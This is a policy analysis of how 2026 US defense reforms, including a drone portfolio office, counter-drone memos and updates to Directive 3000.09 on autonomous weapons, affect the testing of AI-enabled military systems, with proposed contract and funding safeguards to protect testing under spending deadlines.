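A memo that Hegseth signed on June 29, 2026, altered who controls testing more than any other change that year. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) puts one director, who reports to the deputy secretary, in charge of most uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, the software that runs them, and defenses against enemy drones. The portfolio excludes existing major programs and the Navy's current medium boat.

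The director decides when a system is ready for mass production, oversees its operational testing and sets its safety certification standards. The director can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. This could help testers because a single director could stop production on the same day as an accident, whereas several organizations had a say in the Navy's program when its boats collided.

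But the director is also responsible for buying the systems quickly, under a memo that calls speed of execution "paramount" and gives DOT&E no role. DOT&E can still oversee the programs it selects, but the director may now make the final decision on testing for the many cheap drones that DOT&E doesn't select.

Owen West, who helped lead the Drone Dominance Program, now heads the office. That program's trials are a hopeful precedent because they came before the orders and their rankings are public. The director must propose criteria for moving into production within 120 days of appointment and report operational test results to the deputy secretary every quarter. Publishing those criteria would let outsiders see how much proof the office requires.

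The office announced in November that during 2026 it had delivered more than 25,000 systems, for about $782 million, to Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East (Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026)). More than 24,000 of them were counter-drone systems. The rest included over 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 100 surface and underwater vessels. Central Command had announced its first squadron of attack drones only in December 2025, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). If someone collects reports from the units using this equipment, those reports will include information about it that no trial could provide.

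The Navy set up a similar office in August, saying it wanted to correct years of fragmented requirements and buying (Department of the Navy, 2026). This may give testers fewer offices to deal with, but it does not in itself change what they must test.

### The counter-drone memos

On September 28, Hegseth ordered officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as operational risks, in a memo the department released on October 2 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Under a corrected version dated November 5, officials must record any delay or denial of their requests to use such equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

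Parts of the memo should help testing. The task force will keep a shared collection of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for weapon safety reviews, so one service doesn't have to repeat another's work. The memo also calls for cutting the time it takes to approve a system's connection to military networks from months to days or weeks, but only if the system has already passed testing, which gives companies a reason to test early.

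The records of delay are more worrying, because a reviewer who asks for another month of tests will now appear in a report as a source of risk, while Vincent's accounts mention no such record for one who approves a faulty jammer. Waiting does carry a risk when drones are flying over military bases, and reviewers who never see that risk will tend to be too cautious. Recording mistaken approvals as well as delays would be fairer and would take almost no extra work.

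Outside scrutiny has also narrowed. In April 2026, the department's inspector general announced a review of how the services were following the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. In June, the review's subject changed to how well the systems work together, according to the Department of War's *Reannouncement of the "Evaluation of the Military Services' Implementation"* (2026).

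### Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. A November 30 memo sets an October 1, 2027 deadline for the command to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The interim deadlines Vincent reports cover career fields for robotics, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but none concerns testing.

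The October deadline applies to the command itself, so no drone has to be ready by then. A new commander may still want equipment to show on the first day, and a separate test unit inside the command could warn the commander early about faults. Congress has not yet approved the command, so either is possible.

Hegseth also wants $50 billion for autonomous systems from a new reconciliation law (Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*), more than 45 times the budget of the Drone Dominance Program. Unless Congress exempts that money, it would probably face the same 8.3 percent cut every October.

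### What selected cases can and cannot show

| Fault | Where it appeared | Large orders already placed? | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy boat stalls and another hits it | Test | Yes | Reuters |
| Most drones fall short of 10 km | Trial | No | Defense Innovation Unit |
| Some Replicator systems are unreliable | Unclear | Yes | Wall Street Journal |
| Oshkosh's mine-resistant design does poorly | Test | Yes, for 100 vehicles | Marine Corps |
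| Mine-resistant vehicles roll over | Use | Yes | Military accident reports |

Only the rollovers were clearly discovered during use. The newer systems may still have such faults, because most have been in service for a year or less and the military rarely publishes reports of breakdowns.

These programs are also an unrepresentative sample. Outsiders know about the drone trials because the department wanted publicity for them, and about the boat collision because someone gave Reuters the videos. A program with adequate, uneventful testing would attract neither kind of attention, and a badly tested classified program might never come to light. The cases show that a fast program can test before it orders and that another may order before it finishes testing, but not which is more common.

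The drone program may soon allow a better comparison, because it would be buying the same kind of weapon in every round, with a spending deadline close to only half of them. Its first orders came in March 2026, far from any October cut, and the second were due in September. According to Harper, the third trial should start about six months after the second, and the fourth about six months after the third ends, which would put them near March and September 2027. Researchers could compare the number of sorties, the waivers granted and the share of drones that fail inspection in the spring and autumn rounds. The comparison would be rough, because the trials get harder each time and the money may come from different funds.

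## What the autonomous weapons directive requires

The drones in the Drone Dominance Program are weapons, so Directive 3000.09 applies to them even though most cost too little to be on DOT&E's oversight list. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. It requires testing for every weapon it covers and approval by senior officials for some. Neither requirement depends on when the department obligates money.

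The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, though people sometimes read it that way. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department official saying in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but that phrase does not appear in the text. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already corrected the same mistake about the 2012 version.

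The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". American diplomats said in 2016 that the term was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

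### When a weapon counts as autonomous

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. This includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It can still do other tasks by itself, such as finding and tracking possible targets, ranking them, timing the shot and steering to the target.

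If a soldier taps a tank on a screen and a drone follows it behind a hill after losing its radio link, the drone is semi-autonomous because the soldier chose the tank. If the soldier instead draws a box on a map and the drone attacks any tank it finds there, the drone is autonomous. A particular formation of tanks can count as a specific target group, but tanks in general, or all tanks of one model, cannot.

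Some cases are harder to classify. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the operator's choice still covers each of them. If it does, testers would need to check that the drones can tell those tanks from others nearby, which is much harder than recognizing a tank.

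The classification also depends on how the department intends to use the weapon. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision. The department can treat such a drone as semi-autonomous even if its software could attack without an operator. Commanders must get specific approval before using it as an autonomous weapon, unless the directive exempts that use.

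### Software and drones outside the directive

The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or anything that is not a weapon system, such as an unarmed vehicle. The Army's hypothetical reconnaissance drone is therefore exempt, even if artillery crews fire at the targets its model finds. Most planning and intelligence software is also exempt. Other test policies still apply to these systems, including the 2024 manual on operational testing.

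This leaves out some of the AI closest to decisions about strikes. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, reportedly helped organize 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Early in that war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labeled it a military site. NOTUS does not report that a model caused the mistake, but testers of targeting software should look for weaknesses such as outdated data.

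In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, even though software increasingly assigns drones to targets. They want the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This follows the logic of the existing definition, which is based on what a system does rather than what it is made of.

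The proposal is less clear about software that only recommends targets. Its definition would exclude this software if a person approves each strike, but the proposal also calls for covering any software "whose actions can lead to a kill". The broader version could require senior officials to review a very large number of programs and updates.

### Required tests and retests

The testing rules apply whichever acquisition route a program uses and whether or not DOT&E oversees it. A cheap attack drone therefore has to go through developmental and operational testing, just as a major missile program does.

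The directive also requires verification and validation of hardware and software. Verification checks that the system matches its specification, and validation checks that it suits its purpose. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behavior. For a weapon with AI, they must also confirm that its makers can quickly reprogram it with new data. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request new instructions from the operator.

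The directive sets no minimum number of trials and no pass mark. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, and the standard depends on how much harm an unintended attack could do. An office could argue that 32 flights without a failure are enough for a small drone, while a cautious tester might want 299. Some flexibility makes sense, because a jammer that fails does less harm than a missile that hits the wrong vehicle. But that flexibility also lets an office with little time choose the smaller test.

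After initial operational testing, a program must keep collecting data and test further changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. A new operating state, such as a mode in which a drone searches without a radio link, needs its own tests. If an update changes how the drone switches between states, for example from searching straight to attacking, the whole system may need another operational test.

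Much of this retesting depends on direction from DOT&E, which now has far fewer staff. The rule also takes effect after "initial operational test and evaluation", a formal step that a cheap drone bought after a short trial may never go through. Such a drone is not exempt, because the services must separately watch for changes that call for more testing. However, the directive gives little detail on what they should do.

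### Senior reviews and the urgent-need waiver

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from these reviews but not from testing.

| System | Testing under the directive | Senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone that selects its own targets | Required | Both |
| Attack drone whose operator selects the target | Required | None |
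| Supervised defense of a base or crewed ship against sudden or mass attacks, aimed only at equipment | Required | None |
| Supervised defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles, aimed only at equipment | Required | None |
| Autonomous jammer that disrupts equipment without physical force | Required | None |
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone or planning software | Not covered | None |

Many counter-drone systems probably qualify for an exemption because they defend bases against fast attacks and target machines. Most of the Drone Dominance Program's drones probably qualify too, since troops fly them and choose the targets. The directive calls for department guidance requiring programs to document each exemption before formal development and again before fielding.

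The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second.

At the first review, the officials check the design, a preliminary legal review and the plans for testing. Before fielding, they must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that its makers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behavior. They also check the operators' training, the final legal review and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service.

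If there is an urgent military need, any of these four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. The testing rules still apply, so the weapon must pass its safety and reliability tests, but the senior officials no longer have to confirm that the tests took place.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires that Congress be notified of each waiver within 30 days, according to the copy in AGORA, an online collection of AI policies. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. Troops could already be using the weapon when Congress receives the notice.

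### A loitering munition bought in September

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area and dives into a target. Suppose an Army office has $40 million in reconciliation funds in September 2026 and finds a company that has already designed one at its own expense. Waiting past October 1 would cost the office about $3.3 million, so it orders 400 munitions on September 25, using terms from an older missile contract. The Army promises them to a unit by June 1, 2027.

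The munition has two modes. In the first, a soldier picks a vehicle on the screen. In the second, which makes it an autonomous weapon, the soldier marks an area on a map and the munition attacks any tank it recognizes there.

| Date | Step | Requirement | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 25, 2026 | Army plans the purchase | Legal review of the intended procurement | Army |
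| Before formal development, if the department develops the munition | Department decides whether to develop it | First senior review | Policy and research under secretaries, vice chairman |
| September 25, 2026 | Army obligates $40 million | None that depends on the signature | Contracting officer |
| Early 2027 | Testers receive the first munitions | Developmental and operational testing of both modes | Army; DOT&E approves the operational test plan if it oversees the program |
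| Before June 1, 2027 | Army prepares to issue the munitions | Second senior review | Policy and acquisition under secretaries, vice chairman |
| After delivery | Company retrains the model | Tests of the change, and new senior reviews if it falls outside the earlier approval | Army, DOT&E and the senior officials |

The first review may not apply here. The directive requires both reviews when the department plans to develop and then field a weapon, but this company finished its design before the Army became involved. Even when the department does develop a small weapon, formal development begins only after the preliminary design review, which can take place under a contract the Army has already signed. In a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, a decision that normally comes before the main development contract, so the first review is more likely to precede the largest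 commitments.

The legal review is the requirement closest to purchase, because it covers an "intended" procurement. But it examines whether the munition would comply with the law, not whether the contract gives testers enough munitions or access to the model.

The Army can therefore order all 400 munitions before any of the senior officials has examined them. It cannot issue them for operational use in the autonomous mode until those officials approve, even if it calls them prototypes. If the officials refuse in May 2027, the money will already be committed. The Army can still use the munitions in the other mode if they have passed their tests, but it will have paid for an autonomous mode it cannot use.

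The old contract terms could also make the second review harder. If they give the Army no right to see the training data, testers may be unable to show whether the model recognizes tanks in general or only those in the company's pictures. The officials could demand more flights, which might take until after June, or accept weaker evidence. The spending deadline would have contributed to the poor contract, and the fielding deadline would leave little time to compensate with more testing.

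A waiver would remove the second review but not the tests. The directive does not define urgent military need. A war could qualify, but an impending 8.3 percent reduction in funding probably would not.

The Army could also avoid the reviews by ordering the munition without its autonomous mode and adding that mode later. The directive does treat an autonomous version of an existing weapon as a new case that needs senior approval. But if the mode arrives in a routine software update, someone in the program has to recognize that the update has changed the weapon's legal category.

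### The January 2026 AI strategy

The department's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 could weaken these safeguards without any change to the directive. It created a board that can waive requirements not set by law, which might include Directive 3000.09 because the directive is department policy. But the directive has its own waiver procedure, so the board may not have the power to waive it. If the board does, it could set aside the testing rules, which the directive's own waiver leaves in force. Congress might not be notified of such a waiver, because the notification law covers waivers "under" the directive.

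The strategy's deadlines for new commercial models and first demonstrations mostly concern AI that the directive doesn't cover. A chatbot that summarizes reports, for example, falls outside the directive however quickly the department adopts it. Demonstrating an armed drone would not count as fielding it, so the second senior review would come later.

A January 9 order also directed the department to make AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's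 technology. If companies can no longer set such limits by contract, the limits depend more on the department's own policies.

### The June 2026 order to update the directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review of the directive every year.

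No updated text appears to be public as of early December, three months after the deadline. On July 24, Just Security described the update as pending. The department may have met the deadline with a version it has not released, but until the text is public, outsiders cannot compare the new test clauses with the old ones. The most important points to check will be whether testing still applies on every acquisition route and whether a waiver can remove it.

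The memorandum directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" without specifying which barriers are unnecessary, but it also calls for "rigorous" measures that include testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A drone trained on summer pictures would have to perform in snow to meet that standard.

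The memorandum lists qualities that tests should protect. Most of them, such as confidentiality and availability, are familiar from computer security. The list also includes reliability, but it doesn't mention unintended attacks, the main concern of the 2023 directive. The directive would still cover such attacks unless the update removes the relevant clauses.

Other provisions could help testers. The memorandum gave the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence until October 3 to submit standard test methods for national security AI, though these may remain classified. It asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. It also requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. An update that testers don't know about can make their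 results useless.

### The dispute over speed and safeguards

The White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. Bondar and Mande argue more specifically that Russia is already using autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from every attack, and that the United States cannot learn as fast by deliberating. They recommend experiments in training exercises, which would fit the existing directive because its definition of fielding excludes exercises and experiments.

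The department has not published how long the senior reviews take, so it is hard to judge how much the directive itself slows anyone down. Most of the drones the department is buying in bulk probably do not need these reviews. Testing takes longer, but the department's general policies would still require operational tests without the directive.

Horowitz sees little cause for alarm in the memorandum. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, he said that behind the rhetoric there was "a lot more continuity here than change". He noted that the department had already announced an update to the directive and said policy should adapt as technology changes. He also told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first. His reassurance is notable because he helped write the Biden-era policies being replaced, but he gave it in June, before a new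 directive was public.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded Project Maven and the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, also thought the memorandum emphasized the right things, including testing. He considered 90 days enough for modest changes but too short for a proper overhaul. He supports moving fast, but warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen". The worry about hurried contracts also applies to the rules themselves, because officials who rush a revision may leave gaps that affect every later program.

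Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a new directive "compresses" testing. He warned that enemies might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or friendly troops to get an ally to close its bases to American forces. The strategic harm from a fault could then be much greater than the damage from one attack. He asked for answers by June 26 but offered no evidence that the department planned to cut testing.

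Long before the memorandum, Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the 2023 directive kept many of the shortcomings of the 2012 version, left "appropriate" human judgment undefined and weakened some requirements by changing "shall" to "will". The change of verb may be less serious than it looks, since officials can read both words as binding, but the 2023 text uses "must" for senior approvals and "will" for testing. The complaint about undefined terms is stronger. It also applies to "sufficient confidence", which gives testers no fixed standard to cite when a program manager wants to stop testing early.

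Congress could settle part of the dispute by putting the rules into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the review process into law and add criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association. The board created by the January strategy could not waive requirements set by law. The bill would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that the weapons work in realistic conditions, though the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds that same year. The full Senate had not taken up the bill when NOTUS reported on it in June.

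### Little evidence of compliance

The department has published very little about how it applies the directive. In October 2023, nine months after the revision, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) described months of questions about whether any weapon had gone through the senior reviews. By June 2026, the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about the subject, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

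A program can go ahead without tests that department policy calls for. DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025 mentioned services that had fielded systems without operational testing, and the Army produced one version of its augmented-reality headset without any. Neither finding concerned Directive 3000.09.

Congress knows more about lethal autonomous weapons than the public does because it receives reports on their approval and deployment. The fiscal 2026 defense law requires those reports to cover legal reviews as well. From the reports and the waiver notices, lawmakers should be able to tell which weapons went through senior review and which did not. These documents would be less useful for judging tests of semi-autonomous drones, which need no senior review.

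The lack of public information about reviews is hard to interpret, because the department may have had few weapons to review or may have reviewed several in secret. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no official statement that it has not.

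## Safeguards that fit fast buying

Officials can protect testing from a spending deadline by changing funding rules so that an office loses less by waiting, or by settling the terms of testing early enough that even a hurried contract includes them. Companies, civilian agencies and some military programs have tried several of these safeguards, but nobody has measured whether any of them improves the testing of AI-enabled systems.

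### Carrying over unspent money

An office that could keep part of its unspent money would have less reason to sign a poor contract in September. In March 2024, the Commission on Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform, which Congress had created to review the Pentagon's budget process, recommended letting the Pentagon carry 5 percent of its operating money into a second year. The commission's chairman, Robert Hale, had warned about hurried deals in 2012, when he was the Pentagon's comptroller.

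Offices hold back money for bills that arrive late in the year, such as electricity, airlift and families' moves, and then spend what is left in a hurry, as in Liebman and Mahoney's model. The Department of Defense's *Activities and Proposals in Support of Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform* (2025) reproduces the commission's warning that this can lead to "counterproductive actions to quickly obligate funds".

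In the same document, from July 2025, the department asked Congress to make 5 percent of its operations money, about $14.5 billion of $293.8 billion, available for two years. It also asked for two years to spend about $6.2 billion on personnel moves, because it makes only 63 percent of the expected payments within the first year. The November draft of the fiscal 2027 spending law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) includes no two-year money for moves in the Army, Navy and Marine Corps personnel accounts.

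The best evidence for letting agencies carry over unspent funds is still the Justice Department's small September rush in computing purchases, but it doesn't show whether carry-over improves contracts or tests. The commission's proposal would also do little for most weapons, because the research and procurement funds that pay for them already last two or three years. It would help most with AI services that offices buy from their operations budgets, such as chatbot subscriptions.

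Drone programs might still benefit indirectly if contracting offices had fewer other contracts to sign in September. But even if the department had moved the whole $14.5 billion out of September 2025, its contracts and grants that month would have fallen by only about 16 percent.

Carry-over would cost the Treasury money, because offices would spend funds that now expire. Lawmakers may also see it as a loss of control and subtract the carried-over amount from the next budget, which would bring back the pressure to spend. The department could publish what each account carried over and why, but it cannot stop a later Congress from taking the money back.

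### What the rule on real needs allows

Federal law limits what an office can buy before a deadline. Under the bona fide needs rule, it may use money only for a real need that arises while the money is available. An Army office with one-year money cannot buy next year's printer paper in September. It can replace supplies it has used, and it can order equipment it needs now even if the factory takes a year to deliver. If the money lasts three years, the need can arise at any time in those three years.

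Under the rule, an office cannot sign a contract just to hold on to money until it decides what it wants, but it can fund tests that will happen later. A set of trials that ends in a single report generally counts as one job, so an office can obligate the full cost in September and hold the trials in the spring. With ordinary funds, the office would usually need research money for the trials and procurement money for the drones.

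The office also has a strong reason to include a second round of tests in the original contract. It can generally use the original funds to pay for work within that contract, even after those funds expire. If it adds the second round later as new work, it needs new funds.

### Exempting test money from the automatic cut

Congress could exempt testing money from the 8.3 percent cut, so that an office could keep some in reserve without losing any of it. This would require a much smaller change to the 1985 law than the White House has proposed.

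An exemption for testing would cost little but would also do little good. An office that had set aside $5 million for retests would save $415,000, but it could save the same amount under current law by obligating the money for a test program before October. The exemption would help mainly with tests that nobody could have planned, such as those needed after an enemy introduces a new kind of decoy.

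Offices would also have a reason to label ordinary purchases as testing. Congress could limit the exemption to money listed in a test plan that officials had approved before the deadline, but this limit would exclude some of the unplanned tests that need the exemption most. No agency appears to have tried such an exemption, so its benefits are conjecture.

### Buying a test lot first

An office can also order a small number of systems now and buy the rest only if they do well in tests. Offices usually do this by adding options to the contract, which let the government buy more at an agreed price without requiring it to. The office obligates no money for an option until it uses it, and must then use money that is available on that day.

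Buying in stages mainly limits the damage from a poor contract or a missed fault. Its record in military buying is fairly good. The mine-resistant truck program and the Drone Dominance Program both used small test orders, but the Army kept producing its augmented-reality headset despite bad results. An option to order more protects the buyer only if someone is willing to decline it, so the contract should state which results the office needs before it can use the option.

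Companies have reason to dislike options. A drone maker cannot easily borrow money for a factory based on orders that may never come, and it may charge more for a small first lot. Publishing the pass mark and the option price in advance would help a company that trusted its product plan for the larger order.

The government can also stage a purchase with the "first article" clause in federal procurement rules, which lets it order the full quantity but test the first units before it approves production of the rest. Under the standard clause, a company that buys parts for the remaining units before approval does so at its own risk. The government has used this clause for ordinary manufactured goods for decades. Using it for AI models is largely conjecture, because approval of the first units is weak evidence of how a model will perform after the company retrains it a month later.

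This kind of order can protect the whole sum from a deadline, provided that it binds the Army to buy. If the Army must buy the remaining drones once they pass a defined test, the full price probably counts as an obligation from the day of signing. If the Army can back out for any reason, the later drones are in effect an option, and the money for them can still expire at the deadline.

### A $100 million drone order in September

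Suppose that in September 2026 an Army office has $100 million in reconciliation money for small reconnaissance drones that cost $50,000 each. It plans to spend $95 million on 1,900 drones and $5 million on tests. The company can deliver 300 drones in January 2027 and 200 a month after that. Testing runs from February through April.

The office could order everything at once. It could instead obligate $20 million for 300 drones and the tests, with options to buy the other 1,600. Or it could order everything but forbid production of the last 1,600 drones until the first 300 pass the tests. Under either of the last two plans, the company needs two months to restart production after the tests.

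| | Single award | Test lot with options | Full order with a production hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money obligated in September 2026 | $100 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| Loss to the October 2026 cut | None | $6.6 million | None |
| Drones delivered by the end of testing | 900 | 300 | 300 |
| First unit receives tested drones | May 2027 | May 2027 | May 2027 |
| Last delivery if the drones pass | September 2027 | February 2028 | February 2028 |
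| Total number of drones | 1,900 | 1,767 | 1,900 |

Staging delays the full fleet by five months, but it does not delay the first use of tested drones, because the first unit can use drones from the test lot. The single award is faster for the first unit only if the Army skips the tests and issues the drones in January or February.

The value of the test lot depends heavily on the kind of fault. If the model mistakes tractors for tanks and the company can fix the error with an update, having 900 drones instead of 300 makes little difference. If every drone needs a new camera at $10,000 each, the test lot saves $6 million in repairs, slightly less than the office lost to the cut.

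If the design is useless, the single award wastes $45 million on the 900 delivered drones and perhaps another $10 million on canceling the rest. The test lot wastes $15 million, which is $40 million less. That saving justifies the $6.6 million loss if the chance of such a failure is above about 17 percent. This threshold is higher than the 8.3 percent in the simplest version of the calculation because here the Army can stop deliveries partway through.

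The production hold gives the same protection and avoids the cut, so it looks like the best of the three if a company will accept it. The company might refuse, or it might charge more to cover its waiting time. Charging 5 percent more for the last 1,600 drones would add $4 million, and the company could demand a similar premium for options. If the drones failed and the Army canceled the order in May 2027, the office could use the released money for another design, but it would lose 8.3 percent of anything still unobligated that October.

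With other kinds of money, the test lot can look much better or much worse.

| Source of the $100 million | What happens to the $80 million kept for options |
|---|---|
| Operations money that lasts one year | The office loses all of it on October 1 |
| Procurement money in its first year | The office keeps all of it but has obligated only 20 percent, against a benchmark of 80 percent |
| Procurement money in its last year | The office loses all of it on October 1 |
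| Reconciliation money | The office loses $6.6 million |

Options therefore suit money that has at least a year left before it expires. For money in its first year, the main obstacle is the department's own benchmark, which senior officials could relax for staged purchases without action by Congress. If the money is about to expire, the office would need a production hold or other funds for the later drones.

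### Testers and test rights in the contract

The cheapest safeguard is to let testers read a contract before anyone signs it. They could notice that it provides too few test drones or omits the right to examine the model. The benefit is easy to see, although the evidence comes from GAO's comparison with successful companies and Air Force testers' recollections rather than a measured effect.

A tester who spends two days on each draft contract could review about 100 in a working year but only about ten in September, so a rule requiring review of every contract might leave many unsigned at the deadline. The department could have testers review standard terms in the spring, then give them ten working days to comment on large or unusual orders. If they did not reply in time, the office could sign.

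The standard terms should give the government four rights that testers of AI need:

- to run their own data through every version of the model
- to examine the training data, so that they can find overlaps with the test set
- to receive the system's records from trials and use
- to keep testing after the award, which FEMA could not require of its planning tool

A contracting officer can copy these terms as quickly as the old ones. Official guidance, Project Maven and the FEMA case show problems when such rights are missing. There is less evidence about how well the terms work once an office has them.

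Companies may regard their training data as their most valuable property, and some would raise their prices or refuse to bid if they had to hand it over. But testers rarely need to own the data. They could examine it on the company's premises and take away only their findings. If a company refused even that, the office could still buy the product for uses where a mistake would do little harm.

### Paying for tests and sharing them

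A contract can give testers all the rights they need but no money to use them. When an office signs a contract, it could set aside money for testing and prohibit spending it on more drones. This could protect later rounds of testing, which are the easiest to drop when a program runs over budget. The need for retests is well documented, but the idea that a reserve would preserve them is conjecture.

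The reserve should be based on the test plan. A fixed percentage of the order would be simple but wrong for many purchases, because the number of trials does not depend on the size of the order. In the earlier calculation, twelve combinations of weather, light and camouflage took 384 flights. At $5,000 a flight, that costs $1.9 million, which is about 2 percent of a $100 million order but nearly all of a $2 million order. The $5 million in the Army example would pay for two full rounds of flights and leave almost $1.2 million for analysis.

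An office that runs out of money can sometimes move funds from another budget line without asking Congress first. For research money, the limit in July 2025 was $15 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever was lower, so a program with a $30 million line could move only $6 million. The Department of Defense asked Congress to raise the limit to $25 million and drop the percentage rule. The change could help an office pay for an urgent retest, but the office could just as easily use it to take money away from testing.

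Small programs could save more by sharing test plans. Testers could write one plan for all small drones that recognize vehicles, setting common measures, weather conditions and test pictures that developers haven't seen. DOT&E or a service's test agency would approve the plan once, and each program would add a few pages on how its drone differs. An office could attach the plan to a September contract in a day.

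The Drone Dominance trials come close to a shared test plan, since 23 designs flew under the same rules. The mine-resistant trucks also went through common blast tests. Neither case shows that a shared plan would find faults in AI models. Companies would learn what earns a good score and might neglect everything else, and a new kind of sensor could fail in ways the plan did not cover. Testers can reduce both problems by changing the hidden test pictures every year and requiring extra tests for unfamiliar features, but each addition reduces the time the plan saves.

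### Limited fielding and retests after updates

A service could also meet a fielding deadline with a small number of systems and set written limits on their use. The Army might give its first 300 drones to two battalions for use in daylight and clear weather, and require a second source to confirm any target the model finds before artillery fires at it. Officials could allow use in fog once testers had finished flying the drones in it.

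Limited use can also reveal rare faults that a trial is likely to miss. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 missions has about a 32 percent chance of appearing in 384 test flights. If the two battalions fly each drone ten times, for a total of 3,000 missions, the chance rises to 95 percent. To find these faults, soldiers would have to record what went wrong and someone would have to read the records.

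The military already fields some systems before it has finished testing them, so there is some precedent for allowing limited use. Enforcing the limits is harder, because a commander under fire may ignore a rule against flying a drone in fog. The company could lock untested modes in software, and permission for limited use could end on a fixed date unless an official renewed it. Some troops would still lack a useful drone for several months, which may be unacceptable in a war.

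The contract should also state which model updates require new tests, a choice that the 2024 testing manual tells programs to make in advance. One possible schedule for the drone is:

| Change | Tests before troops receive it |
|---|---|
| Repair to software outside the model | Check of the repaired part and its connections to the model |
| Model retrained on more pictures | All stored test pictures, then flights in conditions where the answers changed |
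| New camera or onboard computer | Stored pictures on the new hardware, then flights in every condition |
| New mode, such as searching without a radio link | New operational test |

Testing an update on the stored pictures overnight costs little. Test flights cost far more, and a company may need to send out an update within days to counter a new enemy decoy. Officials could then approve the update after the overnight test, keep the old version ready in case the new one fails, and finish the flights later. No published record shows how often programs follow this schedule or how many faults it catches.

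### Independent review scaled to possible harm

How closely DOT&E oversees a program now depends partly on what the program costs, which is a poor guide to the harm a cheap AI-enabled weapon could do. It would be better to base oversight on the harm a failure could cause. The program office could test a chatbot that orders meals. A service's independent testers could handle a reconnaissance drone whose alerts guide artillery, and DOT&E could approve the test plan for a munition that chooses its own targets. This would make it more likely that someone outside the program finds a dangerous fault before troops use the system.

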